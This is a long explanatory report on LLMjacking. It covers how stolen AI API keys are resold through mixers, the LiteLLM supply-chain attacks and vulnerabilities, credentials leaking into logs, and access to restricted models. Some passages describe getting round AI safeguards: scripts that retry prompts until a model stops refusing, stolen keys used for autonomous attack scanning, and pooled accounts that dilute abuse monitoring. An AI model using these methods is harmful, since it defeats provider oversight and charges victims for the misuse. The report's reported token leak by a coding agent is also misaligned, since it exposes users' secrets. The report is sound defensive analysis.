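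Some resellers may not use stolen credentials. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* distinguishes services that break AI providers' terms from the trade in stolen authentication secrets, which it treats as explicitly illegal. A buyer who sees only a low price and a payment page may not be able to tell which kind of service it is.

Resellers offer access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97% below the official price, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. Yet Google found that the average price of stolen or resold AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026. The two figures probably describe different stages of the trade, since the discounts apply to what users pay for access and Google's figure is what buyers pay for an account. If a company's account can yield $100,000 worth of model use in a day, its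 price could double many times and resellers could still offer large discounts. Collier's remark that criminals pay well for corporate AI accounts and very little for private ones supports this reading.

### Jet Night's prices and its victim's bill

Jet Night, one of the mixers in Google's report, sold an unlimited plan for about $60 a month that it claimed gave access to the most advanced models. Google puts the price of a comparable legitimate subscription at $100 to $250. A thief who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

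$1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 calls = $2 per call

$1,000,000 ÷ 8 hours = $125,000 per hour

At $2 a call, a subscriber would use up the $60 monthly fee in 30 calls. Jet Night would need a month's fees from almost 16,700 subscribers to cover the charges from those eight hours. It could ignore these costs because it kept the fees and somebody else paid for the calls.

Two dollars is a lot for one call. At the average Claude 2 price in Sysdig's calculation, it would buy 125,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, so Jet Night's customers were probably using much more expensive models, sending very long inputs, or both. Coding agents could produce such calls, because they often resend a long history of their work to the model at each step.

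The result depends on rounded figures. Help Net Security and Clubic both attribute the whole amount to the eight hours of calls, but Infor.pl mentions the calls and the cost in separate sentences. If the million dollars includes charges from other days, the cost per call was lower. Even if the calls account for the full amount, reaching $100,000 would take about 48 minutes. TechRadar says in its own words that costs can reach six digits "in six minutes", but the Google passages it quotes do not support this.

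Unit 42's figures for transfer stations imply a much lower cost per call. Unit 42 says the stations can generate tens of millions of calls a day and hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, which comes to less than ten cents per call. If all 200,000 requests in CrowdStrike's case had succeeded, they would have cost $2,000 at one cent each, or $400,000 at Jet Night's $2. A victim can therefore infer very little about the loss from the number of requests without knowing which models were used and how much text was involved.

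Google argues that Jet Night could make a profit at its prices only by using stolen keys, but a reseller might also profit at those prices if most subscribers used very little, or if it secretly gave them a cheaper model than the one it advertised. The stronger evidence of theft is that Google connected a thief's keys to the service, and that Jet Night announced several outages on its Telegram channel, which Google thinks probably happened when victims discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys. The outages also suggest that revocation hurts a mixer, at least until it finds new keys.

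### What buyers do with the access

Most of the users Sysdig observed in 2024 wanted entertainment. About 95% of the prompts it analysed involved role-play, in which the user talks to the model as if it were a character in a game, and most of these conversations were sexual. Role-play involves many exchanges, so it can become expensive even when no one is trying to cause harm. One user wanted help with a picture puzzle. Another, apparently at a university in Russia, was working on a final project about a chatbot to give students their timetables and grades. Sysdig suggests that sanctions created part of the demand, since Amazon and Microsoft had restricted their services in Russia. It also found that thieves were selling access to people whom AI companies had banned.

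Sysdig could read prompts only from people who had not checked whether the account logged them. More careful thieves avoided accounts with logging enabled or turned it off. Someone writing malware has more reason to check than someone writing erotic fiction, so the 95% figure probably understates the share of serious crime.

By 2026, some sellers were offering stolen access for use in attacks. The security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August, in research covered by Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*. On one forum, a seller advertised MONST3R-AI as an autonomous penetration-testing platform, in which an AI agent looks for weaknesses in computer systems. Testers normally do this with the system owner's permission. A buyer of MONST3R-AI enters stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models,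 sets a spending cap and gives the agent a list of targets. The seller does not host a model, and the owners of the keys pay for the scans.

The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, citing its own dashboard, but Bitsight could not verify the numbers. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate, but that depends on how serious the accurate ones were. One serious flaw can be enough to break into a company, but automated scanners also report harmless settings and faults that do not exist. The advertisement is better evidence that someone sees a market for such a tool than that the tool works.

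Help Net Security writes that the setup sidesteps the provider's safety training. A stolen key alone can't do that, because it doesn't remove the model's own refusals, though MONST3R-AI may have some other way to get around them. The stolen keys clearly provide free use and someone else's name on the account.

Hijacked accounts may make refusals less of an obstacle. In 2024, Sysdig found that a thief had asked a model to write a script that would send requests automatically and retry whenever the model refused. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so repeated attempts sometimes succeed. The thief doesn't pay for the failed attempts and, like Storm-2139's users, risks only someone else's account.

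There is less evidence of attacks carried out with stolen access. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, said in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that misuse had gone from college homework to building an offensive tool in about 24 months. But the tool she meant needed no stolen key, because it ran on a model server that its owner had left open on the internet, and Sysdig saw only tests. Many buyers may lack the skill to do much more. *AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, describes forum sellers offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok while other members asked one another for help with basic setup.

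Bitsight found that skilled criminals were taking more interest in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On a rented server, no AI provider checks the requests or bans the user, and some forum members remove the model's refusals themselves. This could reduce demand for stolen keys among the people best able to do harm. But Google's rising account prices suggest that plenty of buyers still want commercial models. Experienced criminals may be moving to open models while a larger group of less skilled buyers pays for convenience.

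Bitsight also found that discussion of AI on the forums grew by 45% while mentions of ransomware fell by 49%. These figures only count words in posts, so they don't establish that criminals have given up ransomware for AI. Help Net Security notes that police takedowns and moves to closed channels probably explain part of the fall.

Some groups steal computing power and run their own models on it. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, described cases in which criminals and state-linked hackers broke into companies' cloud servers and installed models there. LB.ua reports that one case involved a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States. The victim still pays for the computing power, but the AI companies do not see the prompts.

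### Warnings and bans reach the victim

When a provider detects harmful requests made with stolen access, they appear to come from the victim's account, so its usual measures affect the victim rather than whoever made the requests. A warning email like Microsoft's might at least alert the victim to the theft, but a suspension would shut down the victim's own chatbot, while the reseller could move its subscribers to another key in the pool.

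Some resellers offer "guaranteed access", according to LB.ua, and promise new credentials free of charge if the provider blocks the first account. The subscriber may notice only a short interruption. A ban does little to deter these buyers from misuse, because they have no account of their own with the provider to lose. Someone the provider has already banned can return through a mixer under the name of a company in good standing.

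Pooling also makes misuse harder to recognise. Abuse monitoring often depends on patterns, such as repeated questions from one account about the same kind of weapon or malware. A mixer can combine hundreds of people's prompts in one account and spread one person's prompts over many. If someone works on an attack for a week, each provider account might contain only a few of the relevant prompts, mixed with other people's homework and role-play. The mixture may still reveal the mixer, as the odd variety of models and regions did in CrowdStrike's case, but the provider would learn only that someone is reselling access, not which subscriber is dangerous.

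The victim may have trouble proving its innocence. If the intruder deleted the prompt logs, or the company never kept any, its records would show only that someone had used its valid credential to call a model. It would have to separate the thief's requests from its own by time, network address or choice of model. A small company without a security team could find this difficult, especially if it learns of the theft from a suspension notice and loses access to its account at the same time.

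An attack with a tool like MONST3R-AI would split the evidence further. The company under attack would see the network address the tool scanned from. The model's provider would see the prompts and the name of the company whose key was used. Neither would necessarily learn who bought the tool. If buyers go through a mixer, its server is the most likely place to find both a subscriber's identity and their prompts. Storm-2139's proxy, for example, allegedly logged its users' prompts.

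## LiteLLM: a gateway that holds many keys

The intruder in Google's report gained administrator credentials for a LiteLLM gateway, which is a better target than a single model key because it holds the keys for every model provider its owner uses. LiteLLM is open-source software from the company BerriAI. In March 2026, criminals published malicious versions of it that stole secrets from the machines that installed them. That year, researchers also found several ways for an ordinary user of a genuine LiteLLM gateway to take it over or steal its keys.

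### What a gateway gathers in one place

Suppose the online shop grows to twenty applications, each using models from three providers. It may then have to store sixty provider keys. A gateway reduces that number to three, and each application gets a gateway key instead. LiteLLM calls these virtual keys. According to the security vendor Penligent, LiteLLM can track spending by key, user and team.

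The shop can then replace a provider's key in one place, set a budget for each application and apply the same filter to every application. It can also change providers without rewriting its applications, which Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) lists as one reason for using LiteLLM.

These benefits last only as long as the shop controls the gateway. Budgets and filters are settings, so an attacker with administrator rights can switch them off. The attacker can also read prompts and answers as they pass through. AI Beat (2026) warns that a compromised gateway could even alter a model's answers. An AI agent, a program that acts on those answers, would then act on the altered version.

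ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* puts LiteLLM's downloads at 97 million a month. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so the number of organisations using it must be far smaller. Some may not know they use it, because developers also build LiteLLM into other AI tools, as Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* notes.

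### From a security scanner to a malicious release

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known flaws. A criminal group called TeamPCP had broken into the systems of Trivy's maker, Aqua Security. According to The Hacker News (2026), Aqua did not replace all the exposed credentials, so the attackers kept their access. On 19 March they published a malicious version of Trivy. They also attached malicious code to 76 of the 77 version labels of a tool that developers use to run Trivy, so a project set to use an old, trusted version could receive the malicious code instead.

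LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes each release. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), explains that the pipeline did not specify an exact version of Trivy and fetched the compromised one. All the steps ran in a shared environment that also contained long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy did not need these credentials to scan the code.

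On 24 March, the attackers used the stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and soon afterwards 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where developers download Python software. PyPI blocked both about 40 minutes after the first appeared. Early accounts seemed to disagree about whether LiteLLM's pipeline had published them or the attackers had uploaded them directly. LiteLLM describes a direct upload, and an advisory from the Python packaging community supports this.

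The malicious code looked for secrets and sent them to a server with a name that imitated LiteLLM's. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists its targets:

- cloud credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft
- SSH keys, which give remote access to servers
- tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines
- database passwords
- environment variables, settings in which programs often keep secrets

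The Hacker News, citing Unit 42's analysis, reports that the variables the code read included those for OpenAI and Anthropic API keys. In version 1.82.8, the code ran whenever any Python program started, even one unrelated to LiteLLM.

LiteLLM says companies running its official container image, a ready-made package of the gateway, were safe because the image specified exact versions of its components. The malicious versions reached people who installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version, or who installed another tool that fetched it. A company could therefore lose its keys in this attack even if it didn't run a gateway.

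### What the 2,488 domains show

In August 2026, two security companies published analyses of files the attackers had collected. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes a 153 GB archive containing 433,909 files. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 records from build systems to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon, Samsung and Cisco. CloudSEK worked from about 434,000 files and counted more than 2,500 organisations.

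Hudson Rock listed a domain if it found signs connecting stolen files to that domain. A listing does not mean that anyone used the stolen secrets to break into the domain owner's systems. The Hacker News also warns that CloudSEK's totals "are not a victim count."

Even the link to a company can be wrong. Hudson Rock found the email address of someone at SiriusXM in one file, but the server names showed that the file came from AdsWizz, a subsidiary. CloudSEK gives its high-confidence label only if the organisation's own domain appears among the identifying details on the build machine. A code repository's name is enough only for medium confidence.

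The list also leaves out some companies that lost secrets, so a company that searches for its domain and finds nothing may still have lost its keys. Hudson Rock found many files that contained passwords and keys but nothing to identify their owner. If each attributed record is one file, Hudson Rock could name an owner for only about 27% of the archive.

Nor does everything in the archive come from the malicious LiteLLM versions. A follow-up article, Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches*, includes breaches that began with Trivy. The evidence for the best-known cases varies a good deal:

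| Organisation | What reportedly happened | Way in | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, an AI startup | Unauthorised activity, which Mercor says it contained | Malicious LiteLLM versions | Mercor's statement |
| Checkmarx, a security company | Intruders entered its code repositories and published malicious software | Trivy | Checkmarx's statement |
| European Commission | Intruders took about 91.7 GB of compressed data through an Amazon cloud account | Trivy | CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions, with high confidence |
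| Telnyx, a communications company | Two malicious versions of its software kit appeared on PyPI, but Telnyx says its own platform was unaffected | The wider campaign | Telnyx's statement on the malicious versions |
| Cisco | Theft of source code | Trivy | Press reports and Hudson Rock |
| Guesty and S&P Global | An extortion group claims to have taken 700 GB and 250 GB | Probably keys from build systems | The extortion group and Hudson Rock |

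Of these organisations, only Mercor has publicly tied its own breach to the malicious LiteLLM versions. Hudson Rock writes that stolen credentials "directly fueled" the extortion of Guesty and S&P Global, but it calls its explanation of how the intruders got in only "likely". Hudson Rock also sells access to the archive through its own product, so it benefits from reporting a large number.

Even so, a company named in the archive should replace its keys without waiting for proof of a breach. The FBI warned in July that criminals would probably use the stolen credentials long after the theft, and TechRadar reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont found some still valid nearly five months later.

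### Three flaws and the rules they broke

The March attackers put their own code into LiteLLM, but genuine versions also had serious security flaws. Each flaw below has a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue of such flaws.

CVE-2026-35029 let any user with a valid gateway key change LiteLLM's settings, which only administrators should be able to do. LiteLLM checked the key but not the user's role. A user with the lowest level of access could therefore read files on the server, replace the administrator's password and run code. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Update*, point out that an attacker needed a valid key. This requirement offers limited protection, because every application behind the gateway has a key and can leak it as easily as any other key.

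BerriAI, LiteLLM's vendor, was slow to deal with the report. Müller writes in *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM* that his employer, the consultancy SEC Consult, contacted the company on 26 February 2026. BerriAI confirmed receipt on 10 March, after a second message, and released a fix on 1 April.

CVE-2026-59823 let a user name their own server as the destination of a request, and the gateway would send the provider's key there with it. Only the gateway's operator should be able to decide where provider keys are sent. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives this flaw a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, compared with 8.7 for CVE-2026-35029. The lower score is misleading for a company worried mainly about LLMjacking, because the flaw gives a thief the provider key that a reseller needs.

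The flaw CVE-2026-40217 let users run their own code on the gateway's server. According to Help Net Security, the intruder in Google's report used it, starting with only ordinary access keys. Code running on the server may be able to read the gateway's master key, which is also the administrator's key, so the intruder probably became an administrator this way. Help Net Security does not date the intrusion, so it is unclear whether a fix was available at the time.

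| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | Before 1.83.0 | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Before 1.83.9, according to Check Point | 1.83.9 |
| CVE-2026-40217 | Before 1.83.14 | 1.83.14-stable, released on 2 May 2026 |

Sources disagree about which versions fixed some of these flaws. On 13 October, the security company Check Point gave 1.83.9 as the fixed version for both CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway*. MITRE's public catalogue entry, *CVE-2026-35029* (2026), gives 1.83.0 for the first flaw, so 1.83.9 was presumably the first version with both fixes. The title of one scanner's listing for CVE-2026-40217, *LiteLLM < 1.25.0*, suggests that only much older versions are vulnerable. That conflicts with the fix in 1.83.14 and is probably a mistake.

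Version 1.83.9 is still vulnerable. Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway* warns that versions 1.83.7 to 1.83.13 remain open to the group of flaws that LiteLLM fixed in 1.83.14. A company that installed 1.83.9 after reading the October news would have fixed the two flaws Check Point reported, but not the one that Google had seen in a real intrusion.

It would also have missed CVE-2026-84377, which appeared in the catalogue on 2 September. LiteLLM's checks were meant to stop users from choosing where a request was sent, but they did not cover every way of setting the destination, so a user could still have the provider's key sent to their own server. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) lists fixes in 1.88.6, 1.96.2 and several other versions, and reports no evidence of exploitation as of 1 December. LiteLLM fixed several release lines separately,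 so a version between 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 may still be vulnerable, and its owner has to check the list.

### Hardening a gateway

Operators can limit the damage from the next missing check by making the gateway's administrative functions reachable only from a separate network. Applications need to send prompts to the gateway, but they never need to change its settings. With this separation, a stolen application key is not enough to use the administrative functions, even if the software fails to check the user's role. LiteLLM has had this flaw more than once. CVE-2026-42271 let any key holder run commands on the server through functions meant for setting up tools, and Help Net Security reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed in June that attackers were exploiting it.

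Operators should also limit where the gateway can send requests, preferably with a firewall outside the gateway. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-84377*, a page the company labels as AI-generated, suggests allowing connections only to approved providers. This would have blocked the theft of keys through either destination flaw, because the gateway could not have reached the thief's server. The list of allowed addresses needs to be narrow, because if it includes every address at a large cloud company, a thief can rent a server there.

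Each application should have its own gateway key, limited to the models and budget it needs. If the shop's chatbot leaks its key, the shop can revoke that key and leave the other nineteen applications running. But CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823 made even the most limited key dangerous, so Check Point advises companies to test whether limited roles actually restrict users. Red Hat (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-42208, that let outsiders read the gateway's database without a key, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) describes another that let them reach tools connected to the gateway, also without a key. A gateway that only internal applications use should therefore not be open to the internet.

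Companies can also check a release before they install it. The simplest method is pinning, which means specifying an exact version, ideally by a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents. A version label alone would not have protected users of the Trivy tool, because the attackers moved the labels. LiteLLM now pins more of its own components. It is also separating its tests, security scans and publishing into isolated environments, and plans to use short-lived credentials for publishing. It signs its container images so that users can check where they came from, but a signature does not prove that a release is safe. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that in October its own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version.

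However, a pinned gateway keeps its old flaws until someone updates it. Dholakia and Jaff plan to wait before adopting new versions of other people's software, and LiteLLM's users could do the same. A delay of one day would have avoided the March release, which was available for only 40 minutes. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, even a day may be too long to wait for the fix, and the operator has to block the affected function in the meantime.

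LiteLLM now pays outside researchers up to $3,000 for reporting a way to compromise its supply chain, far less than the bill Jet Night's supplier ran up for a single victim.

### One gateway or many scattered keys

Suppose a company has *n* applications, each with its own provider key and a probability *p* of losing that key in a given year. On average, the company loses *np* keys a year. If it moves all the keys into a gateway that has a probability *q* of being broken into in a given year, it loses *nq* keys a year on average. By this measure, the gateway is safer only if it is less likely to be broken into than a typical application is to lose its key.

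If a company has twenty applications, and each application and the gateway has an invented 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the average loss is 0.4 keys a year with or without the gateway. But if the keys are scattered and the applications fail independently, the company has about a 33% chance of losing at least one key during the year and almost no chance of losing them all. With a gateway, it has a 2% chance of losing all twenty.

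The calculation leaves out what happens after a theft, when a gateway has an advantage. Its operator can see which application is spending money and knows where all the provider keys are when they need replacing. A company with scattered keys may not have a list of them. The March malware was well suited to stealing scattered keys, since it searched the places where developers leave them on ordinary machines. But a gateway attracts more skilled attackers than a typical application does, and its software is complicated. LiteLLM's record in 2026 makes it hard to assume that *q* is small.

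A gateway still looks like the better choice for a company with many applications and staff who can install fixes within days, provided that the gateway's administrative functions are out of reach and it can send requests only to fixed destinations. Li Zhao of the security company Black Duck, quoted by ITPro, recommends guarding gateways as closely as identity systems. A firm with two applications and nobody to follow security notices would probably do better to give each application its own provider key with a low spending limit. Large companies can also run a separate gateway for each division, with different provider keys in each, so that one break-in exposes only part of their access.

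## Credentials exposed through logs and debug output

A company can lose the keys in its gateway without a break-in there if the gateway, or a program that calls it, writes them to a log. A log is a program's record of its work, which developers use to find faults and managers use to check spending. Most companies guard their logs less closely than their secret store, the system that hands keys to the programs that need them. Developers, support staff and often an outside monitoring company can read the logs, and old copies may stay in backups for years. A key copied from a log works until someone revokes it.

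### How a secret gets into a log

Credentials leak most directly when a program logs whole requests. The credential usually travels in a header, one of the short labelled fields sent alongside a request's text to tell the receiving server how to handle it. LiteLLM's gateway had a fault of this kind in March 2026. Operators can add their own guardrails to the gateway, which logs each guardrail's result. LiteLLM explains that if a guardrail returned the entire request instead of a short verdict, the gateway could log that too, with the caller's key in readable form. The key then appeared in spending records that administrators could open, and in traces (step-by-step records of a request) that anyone with access to the monitoring system could read.

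LiteLLM rated the fault as high severity and fixed it in version 1.82.3. Its report lists the duration as unknown, so operators can't tell from it how far back to search. LiteLLM advised them to install version 1.82.3 or later. Six days after the date on the report, operators following that advice could have installed the malicious versions 1.82.7 or 1.82.8, which were available for about 40 minutes.

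Some tools record secrets that are never sent in a request. Braintrust, which makes software for tracing AI applications, warns that versions 0.2.0 to 0.27 of its tool may have recorded credentials that a program passed directly to LiteLLM. The confirmed examples include Amazon secret keys, which programs use only to sign requests. The tool could capture these keys because it recorded the function call inside the program, where they were in plain text.

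Prompts and answers contain secrets because people paste secrets into their prompts. The Hacker News (2026) lists personal data, source code, internal tickets and pasted secrets among the data passing through real gateways. A developer who asks a model why a settings file doesn't work may well paste in the whole file, including the database password.

A program that crashes can also expose credentials, because it often prints an error trace, the chain of function calls that led to the crash, sometimes with the values in use at the time. A debug page shows similar details in the browser and may include the program's environment variables. Build pipelines print the commands they run, and open-source projects often publish that output. A developer's computer also keeps a list of past commands, which sometimes include keys. The malware in LiteLLM's October release searched that list, according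 to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*.

### LiteLLM's October release

PyPI offered the malicious version, 1.107.0, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October 2026. LiteLLM's container images contained it from 11:46 to 14:20, so it was available for two hours and 41 minutes in total.

LiteLLM at first believed that the attacker had been able to publish it by using credentials from the company's own logs. The company had found an unfamiliar user account on an internal LiteLLM deployment that was exposed to the internet. It believed the attacker had entered there, and suspected a recently patched flaw. The attacker, it believed, had then taken GitHub tokens from the deployment's logs and used them to impersonate three of its engineers.

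This theory drew on a behavior LiteLLM says it has observed in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In certain situations, a user's GitHub token ends up in a response body, the part of a reply that contains the model's answer. A gateway that logs response bodies then logs the token. Even if this happens, it may not have played any part in the attack.

LiteLLM's observation implies that the leak extends beyond response bodies. A model can't reproduce a real token it has never received, so the agent presumably read the token from a file or ran a command that printed it, then sent the result to the model. In that case, the logged requests would contain the token too. If the agent resends its history with each request, a token picked up in step 3 of 50 could appear in 47 later requests.

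On 23 October, two days after the attack, LiteLLM published a different account, which it calls its canonical record. It warns that parts of its earlier updates were inaccurate or incomplete. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the new account. On 27 May, someone had published a settings file containing the master key to a deployment of LiteLLM's experimental Agent Platform. The team flagged the exposed keys, but the master key was not revoked.

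The attacker used that key on 10 October, 136 days after it was published, to extract a GitHub token from the platform. The platform needed a token only to propose code changes, but the one it had belonged to the organisation's owner and gave access to all of LiteLLM's repositories. The attacker then added build steps that extracted similar tokens belonging to two engineers.

| | LiteLLM's belief on 21 and 22 October | Its analysis of 23 October |
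|---|---|---|
| Way in | Probably a recently patched flaw in an internal deployment | A master key in a public repository since May |
| Source of the first GitHub token | The deployment's logs | The Agent Platform |
| Source of the other two | The same logs | Build steps that the attacker added |

LiteLLM's general warning about mistakes in its early updates doesn't list the log theory among them. But the later account gives another source for all three tokens, so there is little need for the log theory. The October attack is therefore good evidence of what attackers can do with an unrevoked key, but weak evidence that they are searching gateway logs. The behaviour LiteLLM reports in Claude Code would still be dangerous on any gateway that records full responses.

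After March, LiteLLM had allowed only one account, tied to a particular laptop in its office, to publish releases. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the company temporarily widened this right at the start of that week so that two engineers could release bug fixes daily. The attacker triggered the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The approval step was meant to require two people, but GitHub tokens are bearer credentials, so one person with two tokens could pass it. The altered release process fetched its code from a repository whose name differed from LiteLLM's by one hyphen.

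The cloud-security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, according to The Vanguard USA. The security company Socket says LiteLLM normally gets about 23 million downloads a week, which would be roughly 237,000 in the 104 minutes that PyPI offered the malicious version. If traffic was average that morning, about four in five downloads were of other versions, presumably because users had pinned them.

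The malware also tried to read the table where a LiteLLM gateway stores its provider keys. Socket cautions that this shows the attacker's intent but doesn't establish that the attempt succeeded against any particular gateway. Wiz did see the attacker testing other stolen credentials, for Amazon, about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' machines, to find out which could reach models on Bedrock.

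### Laravel's debug mode and DeepSeek's log database

The server in Sysdig's first LLMjacking case, from May 2024, had the flaw CVE-2021-3129 in Ignition, which shows error pages to developers who use the Laravel web framework. In Ignition versions before 2.5.2, a stranger could run code on the server if the site's owner had left debug mode on. That code had the same access as the web application, so it could read the application's credentials, although the flaw did not itself display them. Sysdig traced the stolen cloud credentials to this server, and the intruder probably read them this way.

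By then a fix had existed for more than three years. Switching off debug mode would also have closed this route, even on the old version, and the owner would have lost nothing because customers have no use for a developer's error page.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, exposed its logs by leaving a database open to the internet, rather than through a software flaw of this kind. Wiz found the database in January 2025, with more than a million lines of logs containing chat history, secret keys and details of the company's internal systems. Fortune (2025) reports that it had no password and that the researchers found it "within minutes" of starting to look. Visitors also had full control over database operations, so they could presumably have altered or deleted records as well as read them. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz got in touch.

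Wiz's discovery proves that strangers could have copied the keys, but not that anyone did. Any copied keys would have kept working after DeepSeek closed the database, so the company also needed to replace every key in those logs, though it had no equivalent fix for the exposed conversations.

DeepSeek's users had no control over how the company logged what they typed, and a business that rents a model has only limited control over how its provider logs prompts. The business can remove secrets from its own logs, but the provider may have stored the prompts that contained them, as Azure does for abuse monitoring. Only a filter that removes secrets before a request leaves the business keeps them out of both sets of logs.

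### What investigators need from the logs

A company could avoid these leaks by logging nothing, but it would then have trouble investigating a theft. LiteLLM's attacker used the third engineer's account to delete the records of the release process, which left investigators with less evidence. The missing records may be one reason why the company's first explanation was wrong. Similarly, an LLMjacking victim that kept no prompt logs has less evidence to show the provider that it wasn't responsible for the misuse.

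There are also commercial reasons to keep full prompts and answers. Developers who want to improve a chatbot need to read many real conversations. LiteLLM's blog (LiteLLM, 2026) lists an October post about a product that finds repeated failures in thousands of agent traces, and a November post about turning production traffic into tests of models.

An investigator can answer most questions about a stolen key without the logged text, though. A few short fields, none of them secret, show which credential the thief used, when, from what network address, with which models and at what cost. The investigator needs the text only for narrower questions, such as what the thief made or whether an answer disclosed a customer's data. The shop can therefore keep the short fields for a long time and treat the text as dangerous to store.

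### A log entry without secrets

Here is how the shop's chatbot might record one question, first by logging everything and then by logging only chosen fields. All the values are invented.

| Field | Everything logged | Chosen fields only |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:07:22 | 3 November 2026, 14:07:22 |
| Application | Support chatbot | Support chatbot |
| Credential | EXAMPLE-KEY-7f3Qm9 | Fingerprint 91c4e2 |
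| Customer | dana@shop.example | Customer code 5d20aa |
| Network address | 192.0.2.44 | 192.0.2.44 |
| Prompt | My parcel to 4 Mill Lane is late. My password is Teapot-88. | 17 tokens |
| Answer | Sorry, Dana. The parcel for 4 Mill Lane left today. | 14 tokens |
| Environment variables | Database password: Walnut-19 | Not recorded |
| Result | Answered | Answered |
| Stored text | In this entry | Item 30718 in the restricted store, deleted after seven days |

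Logging only a list of permitted fields is safer than copying everything and masking the fields known to be dangerous, because masking misses any new field that nobody thought to add. Masking can also introduce faults, one of which led to an outage for a LiteLLM customer in September 2026. LiteLLM had started passing its records of failed attempts through an existing masking function, which mishandled a record containing a reference back to the list it belonged to. Each retry then roughly doubled the record's size, a rate at which one kilobyte becomes a gigabyte after 20 retries, and one of the customer's processes grew to 61 GB. The fault was rare because it also required a failing model provider and an unreachable database. A record limited to the attempt number, model and error code would not have grown this way.

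The fingerprint in the table is a hash, which is easy to calculate from the key but impractical to reverse. The same key always produces the same fingerprint, so an investigator can find every request made with a stolen key even though the log doesn't contain the key. Logging the fingerprint is safe because nobody can guess the key. If an Azure key's 52 characters mix digits with uppercase and lowercase letters, there are 62⁵², or about 10⁹³, possible keys.

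A plain hash does not hide a customer's phone number. A ten-digit number has only 10¹⁰ possible values, and a computer that tries a billion a second would test them all in ten seconds. For customer codes, the shop should include a secret value in the hash calculation and keep that value out of the logs.

LiteLLM has one setting that removes messages from logs and another that removes information about the caller's key, including its hash and the user's identifier. Removing messages takes out the most dangerous material. Most companies would do better to keep the hash, even if they are worried about privacy, because it is the easiest way to connect a request with a stolen key.

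Programs should redact secrets before writing anything to a log. A nightly clean-up job leaves secrets readable until it runs, and by then the monitoring company may have its own copy. LiteLLM has a filter that looks for secrets in a message and redacts them before the request goes to the model. The warning it logs includes only the kind of secret it found, which is all a developer needs. But an operator who follows the instructions for trying out the filter starts the gateway in a detailed debug mode, which also displays the raw request. If the operator forgets to switch this mode off, the gateway will keep recording full prompts, along with any secret the filter missed.

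Personal details need to be masked in logged replies as well as in logged prompts. A tutorial by WiLine demonstrates a setting that masks these details in the log while the model receives the real text. The log replaced the customer's name in the prompt with a placeholder, but the model repeated the name in its reply, which the log stored unmasked. The tutorial points out that a support assistant is supposed to use the customer's name. The gateway's own database held another copy of the request in a different form, so a company has to find every place where the text is stored.

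No filter catches everything, so the full text belongs in a separate store that only a few named people can open. If the chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a day, a thief who copies the store gets 70,000 conversations if the text is kept for seven days and 3.65 million if it is kept for a year. With a short limit, the text may be gone when a slow investigation needs it, but the shop can reduce this risk by suspending deletion as soon as it suspects a theft. It should also send a copy of the short entries to a system where the accounts that produce them cannot delete them, since LiteLLM's attacker erased records with an engineer's ordinary access.

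Debug mode should be off in production, and the shop can make its release pipeline reject any version that has it on. Someone will need debug mode again during an outage, when people are in a hurry. A separate test server with invented data lets them use it outside production.

The shop can test all of this with fake secrets. It puts one invented key in a header, another in a prompt, a third in an answer and a fourth in a request designed to fail, then searches for them in the logs, the traces, the backups and the monitoring company's system. The fakes should vary in form, because a filter that recognises the usual pattern of an API key may miss an ordinary password. The test also has to use the same add-ons as the live system. LiteLLM's March fault exposed keys only when a custom guardrail returned the whole request, so a test on a gateway without such a guardrail would have missed it.

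## Restricted models reached with valid credentials: Claude Mythos Preview and xAI

Most of the thieves described so far used stolen credentials to avoid paying for models that anyone could buy. But a developer that judges a model too dangerous for the public may offer it only to organisations it has approved, which is called restricted release. Someone who gets a working credential for such a model gains abilities that the developer has kept from most people.

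When a developer releases a model only to approved users, access control replaces some of the safety filtering. A filter relies mainly on a request's text, and a request to find flaws in a web browser can read the same whether it comes from the browser's maker or a criminal. The developer can avoid much of this problem by choosing users in advance, and can then let them do work that a public product would refuse. But an outsider who uses an approved user's access can do the same work.

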